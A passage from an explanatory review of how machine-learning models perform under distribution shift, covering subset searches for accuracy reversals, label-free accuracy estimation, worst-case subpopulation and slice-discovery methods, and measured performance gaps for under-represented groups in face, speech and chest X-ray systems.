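3. Choose a subset size, S, and search for S examples on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with in-distribution accuracy.

There are far too many subsets to try them all. OODSelect instead gives each example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights in small steps to minimise

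correlation(in-distribution accuracy, weighted out-of-distribution accuracy) + λ(S − Σsⱼ)²

The second term keeps the sum of the weights close to S, and λ sets how strictly. The correlation uses probit-scaled accuracies. The search uses 60% of the models, and another 20% are used to choose between versions of the search. The reported results are for the last 20%, which were not used in the selection.

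They applied this to seven settings and counted a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal.

| Task and new data | Models | Test cases | Largest reversed subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any abnormality on a chest X-ray, new hospital | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Toxic online comments, different demographic groups | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Tumours in tissue, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
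| Objects in photographs (VLCS), new collection | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Tumours in tissue, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Wild animals (Terra Incognita), new camera location | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Objects (PACS), sketches | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

On the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole test set and about −0.60 on the subset of 55,000 images, though an appendix gives −0.46 for the same subset size. The correlation was much more negative on smaller subsets, reaching −0.97 on 40,000 images, which is still more than half of the test set.

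### What the controls rule out

OODSelect searches for subsets that show a reversal, so finding one proves little without controls. The table compares the largest reversed subsets with random subsets and with sets of the images or comments that models most often got wrong, all matched in size. Rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models cannot dominate it.

| Setting | Selected subset | Selected subset, rank correlation | Random subset | Most-misclassified subset |
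|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Online comments | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Tumours, hospital 5 | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| VLCS | −0.33 | −0.43 | 0.94 | −0.23 |
| Tumours, hospital 4 | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Terra Incognita | −0.40 | −0.54 | 0.90 | −0.22 |
| PACS | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.19 |

The random subsets show that taking fewer cases does not cause the reversal. The held-back models show that the result does not depend only on quirks of the models used in the search. On the X-rays, the result also persisted when the held-back models came from entirely different families of network, though its strength changed.

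Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that rank correlations show the same pattern. For the largest subsets, this is true in five settings. But at hospital 5 and on the PACS sketches, the rank correlation is positive, so the reversal there probably depends on a few unusual models. The evidence is strongest for the X-rays and the online comments.

The most-misclassified subsets are a weak control when they are small. Nearly every model gets nearly everything in them wrong, so accuracy varies little between models and the correlation is close to zero whatever the cause. Large subsets, such as the one with 55,000 X-rays, do show that the selected images are not simply the hardest ones.

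None of the controls rules out wrong labels. In a yes-or-no task, a model that reads a mislabelled X-ray correctly is marked wrong, so better models score worse on mislabelled images. A search for reversals will therefore find these images along with real failures. Differences in labelling rules would have the same effect. If the new hospital records a minor abnormality as "no finding" and the training hospitals did not, the models that best learned the training hospitals' rule will lose the most accuracy. That would be a conditional shift, and removing a spurious feature would not fix it. Label errors alone are unlikely to explain a near-perfect reversal on more than half of the X-rays, but someone would have to reread a sample to measure their contribution.

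The reported size of the subsets also needs careful interpretation. In Jarvis's article, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The 75 percent is the share of X-rays the search could include before the reversal faded. With a correlation of −0.46, the best model overall is not necessarily the worst on that subset. A correlation also doesn't measure how many points of accuracy separate the models.

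### Whether anyone can describe the subsets in advance

A hospital can act on a reversal if it knows which patients are affected, but OODSelect identifies them only after hundreds of models have classified labelled cases from the new hospital.

Salaudeen and colleagues tried to describe the subsets after selecting them. They report that X-ray models with better overall results did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest area or with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs. But one such pleural category made up 68% of the selected subset, only slightly more than its 61% share of the full test set, so a hospital that tested only those patients would not necessarily find that the better models did worse.

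For the photographs, the researchers used AI models to describe what set the selected images apart. The descriptions included "extreme weather conditions" for the PACS sketches and "x-ray or radiographic" for a collection of everyday scenes. The researchers acknowledge that this method was unreliable. Their own examples from the wildlife cameras are more convincing. The selected images include partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the excluded ones show bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight.

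Subsets of different sizes overlapped more than they would by chance, so the search seems to find something stable. Better models usually still did better on the images least like the training images, as measured by an image network's internal features. This is evidence against using distance from the training data alone to find segments where a better model does worse.

### The argument that benchmarks are misspecified

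Reversals could be real even though standard benchmarks rarely show them. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most of these benchmarks cannot reveal a harmful reliance on spurious correlations. According to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a test is useful only if the misleading pattern reverses in the new data or becomes much less informative.

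In the cow example, suppose 95% of cows in training and 90% in the test are on grass. The background still helps, so the model that relies on it is more accurate on both. Researchers would see accuracy on the line and might conclude that the shortcut was harmless. Only a test with many more beach cows would reveal the problem. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues prove that accuracy on the line disappears when a shift meets their conditions for exposing reliance on spurious features. They also find that most of the leading datasets still show accuracy on the line. They recommend building tests from events that break old patterns, such as a pandemic.

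The argument correctly describes what a benchmark can detect, but it does not show how often harmful shifts occur. A researcher who keeps only the datasets without a linear relationship between accuracy before and after the shift will find that better models often fail. Supporters of general improvement can fairly reply that many benchmarks come from real changes of place or time, and that a pattern which still helps after such a change is not spurious in practice. That reply is reasonable for average accuracy over a new population, but it does not address the segments where the pattern fails, such as photos of cows on beaches or patients whose collapsed lungs have not yet been treated.

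### Tests on segments named beforehand

In a more decisive test, researchers would choose the segments before anyone looked at the models' errors. For example, they might choose patients with a collapsed lung and no chest tube, have doctors check the labels, and test many current models on these patients. If the models with the best average accuracy also did best on this segment and on others chosen the same way, improving average accuracy would be a reasonable strategy. If the ranking often reversed, developers would have to choose models segment by segment.

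The models should include large pretrained ones, because reversals in specially trained networks may not carry over to them. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models, which handle images and text, without training them on these tasks, the reversals disappeared, and correlations on the selected subsets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. They warn that this doesn't prove the models are robust, since the training data may have included both sets of images or neither.

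In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 15 vision-language models, now several generations old, on 124 spurious correlations, such as an umbrella in a sunny scene that leads a model to answer "rainy". Every model scored between 30 and 50 points lower on generated images with the misleading feature than on ordinary questions. Models that did better on one set still tended to do better on the other, and the published scores have a correlation of about 0.79. This supports accuracy on the line, but shows that a large gap can remain. The size of the gap partly reflects how the researchers chose the questions, because they built the test from GPT-4o's mistakes and kept only the correlations that lowered the score of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. Such filtering can also distort the trend. Taori and colleagues found a sharp bend in the line on a set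 of photographs that one network had misclassified, where weaker models were close to guessing and stronger ones improved rapidly.

In the same study, fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on images with misleading features raised its accuracy on unfamiliar spurious correlations from 35% to 78%, but lowered its performance on ordinary questions by 14%. At least for that model, the shortcuts had been contributing to its average performance.

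*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) comes closer to choosing segments in advance. It tests image models on subtypes that were missing from their training data but belong to familiar broad categories. Accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points on three datasets and by 7 to 13 on a fourth, while the models' average confidence fell by only 2 to 16. These figures show a large drop in accuracy on segments that nobody picked for their errors. But the study is mainly about confidence, and the drop alone doesn't show whether the most accurate models kept their lead. Ranking current large models by their accuracy on segments like these would answer the question more directly than another search through their mistakes.

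## Measuring the gap without labels or without named segments

Testing a model on segments chosen in advance requires labelled cases from each segment and knowledge of which segments to choose. Developers often lack one or the other. A hospital that has just opened a clinic may have X-rays from its first week but no confirmed diagnoses. Another hospital may have thousands of labelled X-rays but not know which patients its model is less accurate for.

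### Confidence thresholds

Most classifiers give a confidence with each answer, and the average confidence on unlabelled cases can be used to estimate accuracy. A model that is 80% confident on average should be right about 80% of the time. However, networks often stay too confident on unfamiliar data, which makes the estimate too high.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use a confidence threshold instead:

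1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled cases from the training distribution that it did not train on.
2. Find the confidence level t for which the share of those cases above t equals that accuracy.
3. Count the share of unlabelled target cases above t. This share is the estimated accuracy.

Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 labelled X-rays, and 80 of its 100 answers have a confidence above 0.70. At the new clinic, 130 of 200 answers are above 0.70, so the estimated accuracy is 65% and the estimated gap is 15 points. The method assumes only that the share of answers above 0.70 still equals the share of correct answers at the new clinic, not that the same answers are in both groups.

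On new photographs collected for ImageNet's categories, the estimates missed the true accuracy by 0.8 points on average, compared with 6.0 points for estimates based on average confidence. The errors were much larger when the target data contained kinds of object missing from training, which is where a developer most needs an estimate. On Living-17, a set of categories of living things, the average error was 4.2 points for kinds seen in training and 11.4 points for new kinds in the same categories.

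### Agreement on the line

The agreement between two networks is the share of cases on which they give the same answer, and measuring it requires no labels. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) plotted the agreement of many pairs of networks on the training distribution against their agreement on shifted data. Wherever accuracy followed a straight line on the probit scale, agreement did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. A developer can therefore fit the line to agreement and use it to predict accuracy on the shifted data from accuracy on the training distribution.

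For the CIFAR-10.1 photographs, the agreement line is

Φ⁻¹(agreement on new data) = 0.857 × Φ⁻¹(agreement on training distribution) − 0.205

A network with 95% accuracy on the training distribution is at 1.645 on the probit scale. Its predicted value is 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205, or about 1.205, which converts back to 88.6% accuracy. The table compares this prediction with the one from the accuracy line, which requires labels.

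| New test set | Prediction from the agreement line | Prediction from the accuracy line |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 88.6% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 87.6% | 83.6% |

A more elaborate version also uses each network's own agreement with the others. Its average error was 0.3 to 2.1 points on seven of the eight datasets where the lines were straight, and 3.9 points on the eighth, CIFAR-10.2. On Camelyon17, the tumour images from several hospitals, its average error was 5.5 points, compared with 11.9 for the confidence threshold.

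Baek and colleagues point out that developers can check whether to rely on the method's prediction. If the agreements do not lie on a line, as on Camelyon17, they should not rely on it. This check can miss errors, because the agreements for CIFAR-10.2 lay almost perfectly on a line that was slightly wrong. The method also needs at least three networks, although these can be saved versions from one training run. The lines for agreement and accuracy matched only for neural networks.

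Agreement between networks is a less reliable measure of accuracy when the networks share a shortcut. If two networks both misclassify cows on beaches as orcas, they agree but are both wrong. This probably explains why agreement overestimated accuracy in the experiments by Liang and colleagues.

### ODP-Bench

Developers of such methods have mostly tested them on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, often with artificially damaged images. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it calculated the rank correlation between each method's scores for the models and their true accuracy, and called a method effective if the correlation exceeded 0.7.

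The four methods that did best overall were the confidence threshold, agreement, neighbourhood invariance and thresholded optimal transport. Neighbourhood invariance measures how often a model keeps its answer when someone slightly alters the image. Thresholded optimal transport measures how far the model's predicted labels on the new data are from the mix of true labels in the training distribution.

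| Test data | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Neighbourhood invariance | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial damage | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Satellite images, new years and regions | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Wild animals, new cameras (iWildCam) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Tumours, new hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.30 | −0.64 | −0.51 | 0.67 |
| Blond men (CelebA) | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.03 | −0.83 |
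| Women with the illness, chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 | −0.85 |
| Datasets with a correlation above 0.7 | 19 of 29 | 20 of 29 | 15 of 27 | 18 of 29 |

None of the ten methods exceeded 0.7 on iWildCam, on the similar Terra Incognita photographs or on CelebA. Rare groups were especially difficult. Yu and colleagues suggest that networks confidently classify blond men as not blond because most blond people in the training photographs are women. A correlation of −0.83 means that the method tends to rank the worst models highest. A developer would need labels to know that the ranking should be reversed.

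To test whether small segments were the problem, the researchers applied five of the methods separately to each category of another image collection. The average rank correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79, which suggests that spurious correlations were the more likely cause. These results concern only ranking, so a method that overestimated every model's accuracy by 20 points could still have a perfect rank correlation.

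### STAMP

Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, try to rank models without any target data, labelled or not. Their idea is that a reliable model should give similar outputs for consecutive X-rays of one patient, even if the patient's position or the exposure has changed, and more varied outputs for different patients. They took 2,000 pairs of each kind from an American collection, the NIH chest X-rays, and compared each model's probabilities for 14 findings:

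STAMP = 1 − (average squared distance, same patient) / (average squared distance, different patients)

If the two averages are 0.02 and 0.10, the score is 0.8. The researchers scored 44 models and correlated the scores with the models' average AUC on four other collections. The right-hand column shows the correlation when the models' AUC on labelled NIH X-rays is used instead of the score.

| New collection | Rank correlation, STAMP | Rank correlation, AUC on NIH X-rays |
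|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR (Vietnam) | 0.855 | 0.861 |
| CheXpert (Stanford) | 0.851 | 0.869 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.844 | 0.887 |
| RSNA (pneumonia only) | 0.311 | 0.291 |
| Average | 0.715 | 0.727 |

STAMP ranked the models much better than the confidence threshold (0.380 on average) or agreement (0.320), both of which use target images, but the ordinary test on labelled NIH data did slightly better than STAMP. STAMP's main advantage is that it needs only a record of which X-rays belong to the same patient. It also adds some information beyond NIH AUC and model size, since a correlation of 0.54 remained after the researchers controlled for both. On the pneumonia collection, using only the pneumonia output raised the correlation from 0.311 to 0.663.

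The researchers paired photographs of the same class for 27 ImageNet models, so this version needs labels from the training distribution. The correlation was 0.984 on ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, and at least 0.905 on four other test sets.

Because STAMP uses no data from the target hospital, a model gets the same score for every hospital. The score can help a developer choose between models, but it can't show which hospital will be harder or how many points a model will lose there.

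### Why no method works for every shift

A confidence threshold would miss the bank's drop from 90% to 80% in the southern region, where only the relation between inputs and defaults changed. The model assigns the same confidences to the same inputs, so the estimate would stay at 90%. Agreement between models would not change either.

Even when the inputs change, the change may have more than one explanation. In the earlier flu example, 80% of people with flu and 20% of others have a cough. If 10% of a clinic's patients have flu, then 26% of its patients have a cough, and a model that always answers "no flu" is 90% accurate. At a second clinic, 44% of patients have a cough, but nobody has tested them for flu.

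| Possible explanation | Share with a cough | Share with flu | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More people with coughs come, and a cough indicates flu as often as before (covariate shift) | 44% | 15% | 85% |
| Flu has spread to 40% of patients, with the same symptoms (label shift) | 44% | 40% | 60% |

The unlabelled records are the same in both rows, so no method can give the right answer for both. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, without further assumptions, a model's target accuracy can be calculated only if the training data and the target inputs allow just one relation between inputs and labels in the target. Every method therefore relies on an assumption about the shift, stated or not. The assumption is riskiest for tables that lack important variables, such as the census tables in WhyShift.

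### Worst-case subpopulation performance

A developer who has labels but no list of weak segments can ask how badly the model does on the worst segment above a certain size. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, define this quantity. Let Z be the attributes that may define a segment, such as age and race, and let μ(Z) be the model's average loss on people with those attributes. Then

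W_α = the largest average of μ(Z) over any subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the data

There are far too many subpopulations to check one by one, but the worst of them consists of the cases with the highest μ(Z). W_α is therefore the average of the highest α share of values. It also has a form that is easier to compute:

W_α = the minimum over η of { η + E[max(μ(Z) − η, 0)] / α }

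Suppose ten cases all have different attributes, with these values of μ(Z):

0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.4

The average loss is 0.4. With a minimum size of 20%, the worst subpopulation is the last two cases, and W is (0.8 + 1.4)/2 = 1.1. The second formula gives the same result at η = 0.8, since 0.8 + 0.06/0.2 = 1.1. With a minimum size of 30%, W falls to 0.9. If 0.9 is the highest acceptable loss, the developer can report that the model is acceptable on every subpopulation with at least 30% of the cases. Li and colleagues call this smallest acceptable size a certificate of robustness.

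The calculation averages the loss for each set of attributes because individual losses would be misleading. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right one 0, a model with 80% accuracy is wrong on all of its "worst 20%", even if its mistakes are scattered at random. In practice, too few people share exactly the same attributes to average their losses directly, so Li and colleagues train a second model on part of the data to predict loss from attributes, average its highest predictions on the rest, and correct for its errors.

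They tried this on models that predict doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. On the worst 5%, the loss was up to six times the average. They also compared four models that classify satellite images. On images from up to 2013, all four were between 59% and 61% accurate, and DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss. A different model did best on the worst-case measure. It was based on CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP model was 56% accurate and the others 51% to 53%. For Africa, it was 38% accurate and the others 31% to 33%. DenseNet IRM had the lowest overall accuracy of the four.

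One comparison of four models is weak evidence that the measure predicts how models will perform on future data. The guarantee covers only changes in the mix of people already in the data, where the chosen attributes define the mix. W can be far too low if a segment is missing from the data or if the relation between input and label changes.

### Slice discovery

To fix a weak segment, a developer needs to know what its members have in common. Slice discovery methods search for segments, or "slices", with unusually high error rates. They usually examine one model on one dataset, whereas OODSelect compares many models and SHIFT compares two populations.

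*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* applied a simplified version of a method called Domino to a model that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays:

1. A separate image model turns each X-ray into a list of numbers that describes its appearance.
2. A clustering algorithm groups validation X-rays that look alike and receive similar predictions from the heart model.
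3. The researchers assign separate test X-rays to these clusters and compare accuracy in each cluster with accuracy on all other X-rays.
4. They check which recorded features, such as age, camera angle or medical devices, are unusually common in each cluster.

The method found 15 clusters, with accuracy ranging from 61% to 92%. Accuracy on segments based on recorded features ranged from 80% to about 95%. After correction for multiple comparisons, 11 of the 15 clusters differed significantly from the remaining X-rays, as did 8 of 17 segments based on recorded features.

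The least accurate cluster may not represent a particular kind of patient, because the clustering used the model's predictions and could have grouped the X-rays by those alone. The model answered "enlarged heart" for nearly every X-ray in the cluster, and was right on 61% because 61% of those patients had one. This was also the only cluster with a significant difference in AUC. A cluster associated with men with a high body-mass index is more useful to a hospital, because the model found only about 10% of the enlarged hearts in it.

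For several clusters, no recorded feature explained what the X-rays had in common. The clusters depended on the image model used in the first step. A general model produced no clusters associated with lung disease, while a medical one produced four, although the gaps in accuracy were similar. The researchers then tested the method on known segments, which they created by adding a bright line or a hospital tag to some X-rays. The method separated all four combinations, but the researchers had designed these marks to affect the model strongly.

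### How often discovered slices are real

The usual tests also plant known segments. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) used dcbench, a collection of 886 settings in which the weak segment is rare, mislabelled or affected by a misleading correlation. The paper's own method usually ranked first, followed by Domino. *CB-SLICE* (2026) describes a standard score for such tests, Precision@10. For each planted segment, the evaluator takes the ten most typical examples of every discovered slice, counts how many belong to the planted segment, and keeps the highest count.

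This score rewards a method for finding planted segments but does not penalise false ones, so it does not measure how often a reported slice is real. A method that returned the planted segment and 99 meaningless slices would get a perfect score. *HiBug2* (2025) notes that real error slices have no correct answers to check against and that the field has no standard evaluation. In one of its experiments, fixing one slice also improved the model on overlapping slices, so a long list of slices may describe only a few underlying faults.

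People can also misread a real slice. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), users who looked at the same slice formed different ideas about what was wrong. A description could fit most of the images in a slice even though the model did not do badly on every image that fit it. For example, a slice may contain mostly pacemaker patients while the model does well on most pacemaker patients outside it.

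### Confirming a segment on fresh data

Testing many segments of a small dataset can turn up large gaps by chance. Suppose a model is wrong on half of 55 questions, and a developer splits the questions into two nearly equal groups by some irrelevant property. The difference in error rate has a standard error of about 13 points, so it will exceed 26 points about one time in twenty. With 34 such properties, the developer should expect one or two gaps of that size even if none of them matters.

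*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes a two-stage check called JANUS. The developer lists yes-or-no properties in advance, such as "the question is long", and splits the data in half. On the first half, the procedure shuffles the yes and no values to create "decoy" properties, which show how large a gap chance can produce. Properties whose gaps stand out from the decoys' gaps move on to the second half, where the gap must have the same direction and be at least ten points.

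The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic language model, on 115 questions about long documents. In one analysis, 20 of 34 properties had gaps of at least ten points on the first part of the data. Only one stood out from the decoys, and its gap shrank from 36 points to 5 on fresh data. Some shrinkage is normal even for real effects, because the largest gap in a sample is likely to be exaggerated by chance. In a different test, the model made more mistakes on questions that required three lookups than on questions that required one, by 67 points on the first half of the data and 48 on the second.

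Fresh data reduce false alarms but do not eliminate them. Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors among the 115 questions so that no property had a real effect. JANUS still selected at least one property in 23% of trials, and fresh data reduced this to 8.5%. With the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction that applies stricter thresholds when there are more comparisons, the rate was 4.6% before the fresh data and 1.4% after.

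Both stages also make it harder to detect real gaps. In simulations with the same number of questions, JANUS confirmed a true 15-point gap only 4% of the time, and the gap had to be about 46 points for JANUS to confirm it 80% of the time. A search that confirms nothing on a small dataset is therefore little evidence that the model has no weak segments.

Testing one segment takes far less data than searching through many. If the error rate is 55% inside a segment and 40% outside, about 170 new cases from each side are enough to detect the difference four times in five at the usual 5% significance level. The developer should use the segment's description to decide which cases count as inside, rather than their resemblance to the cluster that suggested it. Otherwise the test may confirm that the cluster is difficult without showing that the description is right.

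## How much performance falls for under-represented groups

Developers who already have a reason to check particular segments can test them directly, without first searching for weak ones, as Li and colleagues did with satellite images of Africa. Three influential studies published between 2018 and 2021 did the same for groups of people, using faces, speech and chest X-rays. They found large gaps in performance between groups, but a shortage of training examples explains only some of them.

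### Face analysis by sex and skin type

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial systems that label a face as male or female. Existing photo collections had few dark-skinned women (4.4% of the people in one US government benchmark), so the researchers built a new collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist rated each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers classed the three darkest types as "darker". The table shows the share of each group that the systems misclassified in spring 2017.

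| System | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Overall error rates of 6% to 12% hid most of this disparity. Darker-skinned women were 21% of the people tested but accounted for at least 61% of the errors.

The African portraits tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses than the Nordic ones, which could have produced the same pattern. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison within South Africa, where the portraits were consistent and a fifth of the members had lighter skin. The systems misclassified 24% to 36% of the darker women, and at most 1.6% of the lighter women or the lighter men. There were only about 27 lighter women, so an observed error rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to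 12%, but even that is half the lowest error rate any system had for darker women.

The usual explanation is that the training data contained few darker women, but this is an inference because none of the companies disclosed its data. Dark skin cannot be the whole cause, because Face++ did as well on darker men as on lighter men, although darker men were also a minority in the older benchmarks. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that face shapes, or the ways people present themselves as men or women, may also have differed from those in the training data.

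In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini tested updated systems from the same three companies on the same portraits and found that error rates for darker women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. But systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the original test had not included, misclassified 31% and 23% of the darker women.

### Speech recognition for Black and white speakers

Researchers usually score speech recognition, which turns recordings into text, by its word error rate:

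word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam et al., 2020) compared how accurately systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft transcribed Black and white speakers. It used clips from interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, matched by length and by the speaker's age and sex. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. It was highest for Black men, at 41%.

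The researchers then traced the failure to how the systems processed sounds. On 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers had said in identical words, the five systems averaged 19% errors for Black speakers and 10% for white speakers. Vocabulary and grammar didn't explain the gap. The systems' vocabularies included at least 98% of the words that either group used, and three public language models predicted the Black speakers' next words better than the white speakers'. Koenecke and colleagues conclude that the developers probably trained the systems on too few recordings of Black speakers.

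The results for each place support a more precise version of this claim. A linguist counted features of African American Vernacular English, such as "he a pastor" for "he's a pastor", in 50 clips from each of the three places with Black speakers.

| Place | Speakers | Dialect features per 100 words | Median word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville, North Carolina | 21 Black | 19 | 38% |
| Washington, DC | 39 Black | 9 | 31% |
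| Rochester, New York | 13 Black | 5 | 20% |
| Sacramento, California | 17 white | not counted | 18% |
| Humboldt County, California | 25 white | not counted | 15% |

Black speakers in Rochester had almost the same error rate as white speakers in Sacramento. The Rochester sample of thirteen people is too small to represent the city, but the pattern suggests that errors depend on how much a person's speech differs from the training recordings. People in an under-represented group can still speak much like the majority.

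Some of the gap in this comparison may come from region or recording method, because all the white speakers were from California and all the Black speakers from the East, and the Princeville interviews were on cassette tape. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) avoided both problems by using speakers from Washington State whom linguists had recorded under the same conditions. Each speaker read single words in a fixed sentence, which also removed differences in grammar. Across four systems, the average word error rate was 20% for African American speakers, 15% for white speakers, 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23% for Mexican American speakers.

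The gap between African American and white speakers was ten points on Apple's and Google's systems, two on Amazon's and zero on IBM's. With four speakers per group, one unusual voice can move an average by several points, so the differences between companies may not mean much. The tests date from 2022, three years before publication.

More recent publications add few new measurements. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers*, a 2025 review, finds that studies consistently report higher error rates for this dialect, but the studies it cites as evidence date from 2020 to 2022. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) calls the gaps between standard and minority varieties of English enduring.

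### Under-diagnosis on chest X-rays

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studied the under-diagnosis rate, which is the share of patients with a disease whom a model labels "no finding". If a hospital used the model to decide whom doctors should see first, those patients would wait longest.

The researchers trained models on three American collections, separately and combined. On MIMIC-CXR, from a Boston hospital, under-diagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often even more common among patients in two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women.

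Rarity cannot explain all of this. Patients under 20 supplied 2% of the images and Hispanic patients 6%, but women supplied 48%. The smallest combined groups also did not consistently have the worst results.

The under-diagnosed groups also had fewer false alarms, so the models were biased towards predicting "healthy" for them rather than simply less accurate. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suspect that errors in the labels caused this. Software had extracted the diagnoses from doctors' reports, and doctors are known to under-diagnose some of these groups in other areas of medicine. A model trained on reports with missed diagnoses will reproduce the omissions. The test would then understate the problem, because a sick woman whose doctor missed the disease would count as healthy in the test data too.

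Differences in how common disease is can produce the same pattern with perfect labels. Suppose a model examines 1,000 younger and 1,000 older patients:

| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Sick | 200 | 600 |
| Sick, but the model answers "no finding" | 60 (30% of the sick) | 90 (15% of the sick) |
| Healthy, and the model answers "no finding" | 720 | 280 |
| Share of "no finding" answers that are wrong | 8% | 24% |

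The model misses a larger share of sick younger patients than of sick older ones, yet its "no finding" is more likely to be correct for a younger patient. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found this reversal in their results for younger patients and for women. The under-diagnosis rate is the right measure for a waiting list, because the people harmed are the sick patients the model misses. For a patient with a "no finding", the chance that the result is wrong (the last row) matters more.

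The pattern also differed between collections. On the NIH X-rays, men and patients over 80 had the highest under-diagnosis rates. The estimate for the over-80s comes from a test set with only 37 "no finding" images for that age group. The NIH hospital also admits only people with illnesses it is studying.

Newer models still show gaps on the Boston data. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, published in 2025, tested a model trained on both images and text. The model's under-diagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points. Each group had more than 25,000 images, so chance does not explain the difference.

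### Hidden stratification

Comparing a model's performance across groups requires labels for those groups, and many medical subtypes have no label in the data. "Lung cancer", for example, covers tumours that look quite different. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term hidden stratification for unlabelled subtypes within a class that affect how well a model works.

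A radiologist labeled subtypes in the test images for three X-ray tasks. The hip model's score is the share of fractures it found, and the other scores are AUCs.

| Task | Subtype | Share of the class | Score on the subtype | Score overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture | Subtle fractures | 6% | 90% | 98% |
| Hip fracture | Cervical fractures | 13% | 91% | 98% |
| Collapsed lung | No chest drain | 20% | 0.77 | 0.87 |
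| Abnormal limb | Degenerative joint disease | 43% | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Abnormal limb | Surgical hardware | 11% | 0.98 | 0.91 |

The chest drain is the tube that served as a shortcut in Stanford HAI's example. On patients with one, the AUC was 0.94.

A common segment can be harder for a model than a rare one, as the two limb subtypes show. Limbs with metal screws or plates were 11% of the abnormal class, but the model did better on them than on the class as a whole, presumably because metal is easy to see. Degenerative joint disease was nearly four times as common and had the lowest score. Its signs are subtle, and the original labels had marked only 60% of the affected limbs as abnormal.

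Hospitals often lack the records they would need to find such subtypes. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically important failures do not always correspond to the information developers have, such as age or sex. Some may come from differences in how machines take the images. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), small differences of this kind can lower accuracy even when methods that measure an image's distance from the training data do not flag it as unusual. Grouping images by a network's internal features may also miss these differences, because training encourages networks to ignore them.

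### Fairness corrections at a new hospital

When the groups are known, a developer can train a model to treat them more equally. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the improvement lasts when the model is used at other hospitals. The researchers trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays for four tasks, such as detecting an enlarged heart, and compared groups by age, race, sex, and race and sex combined.

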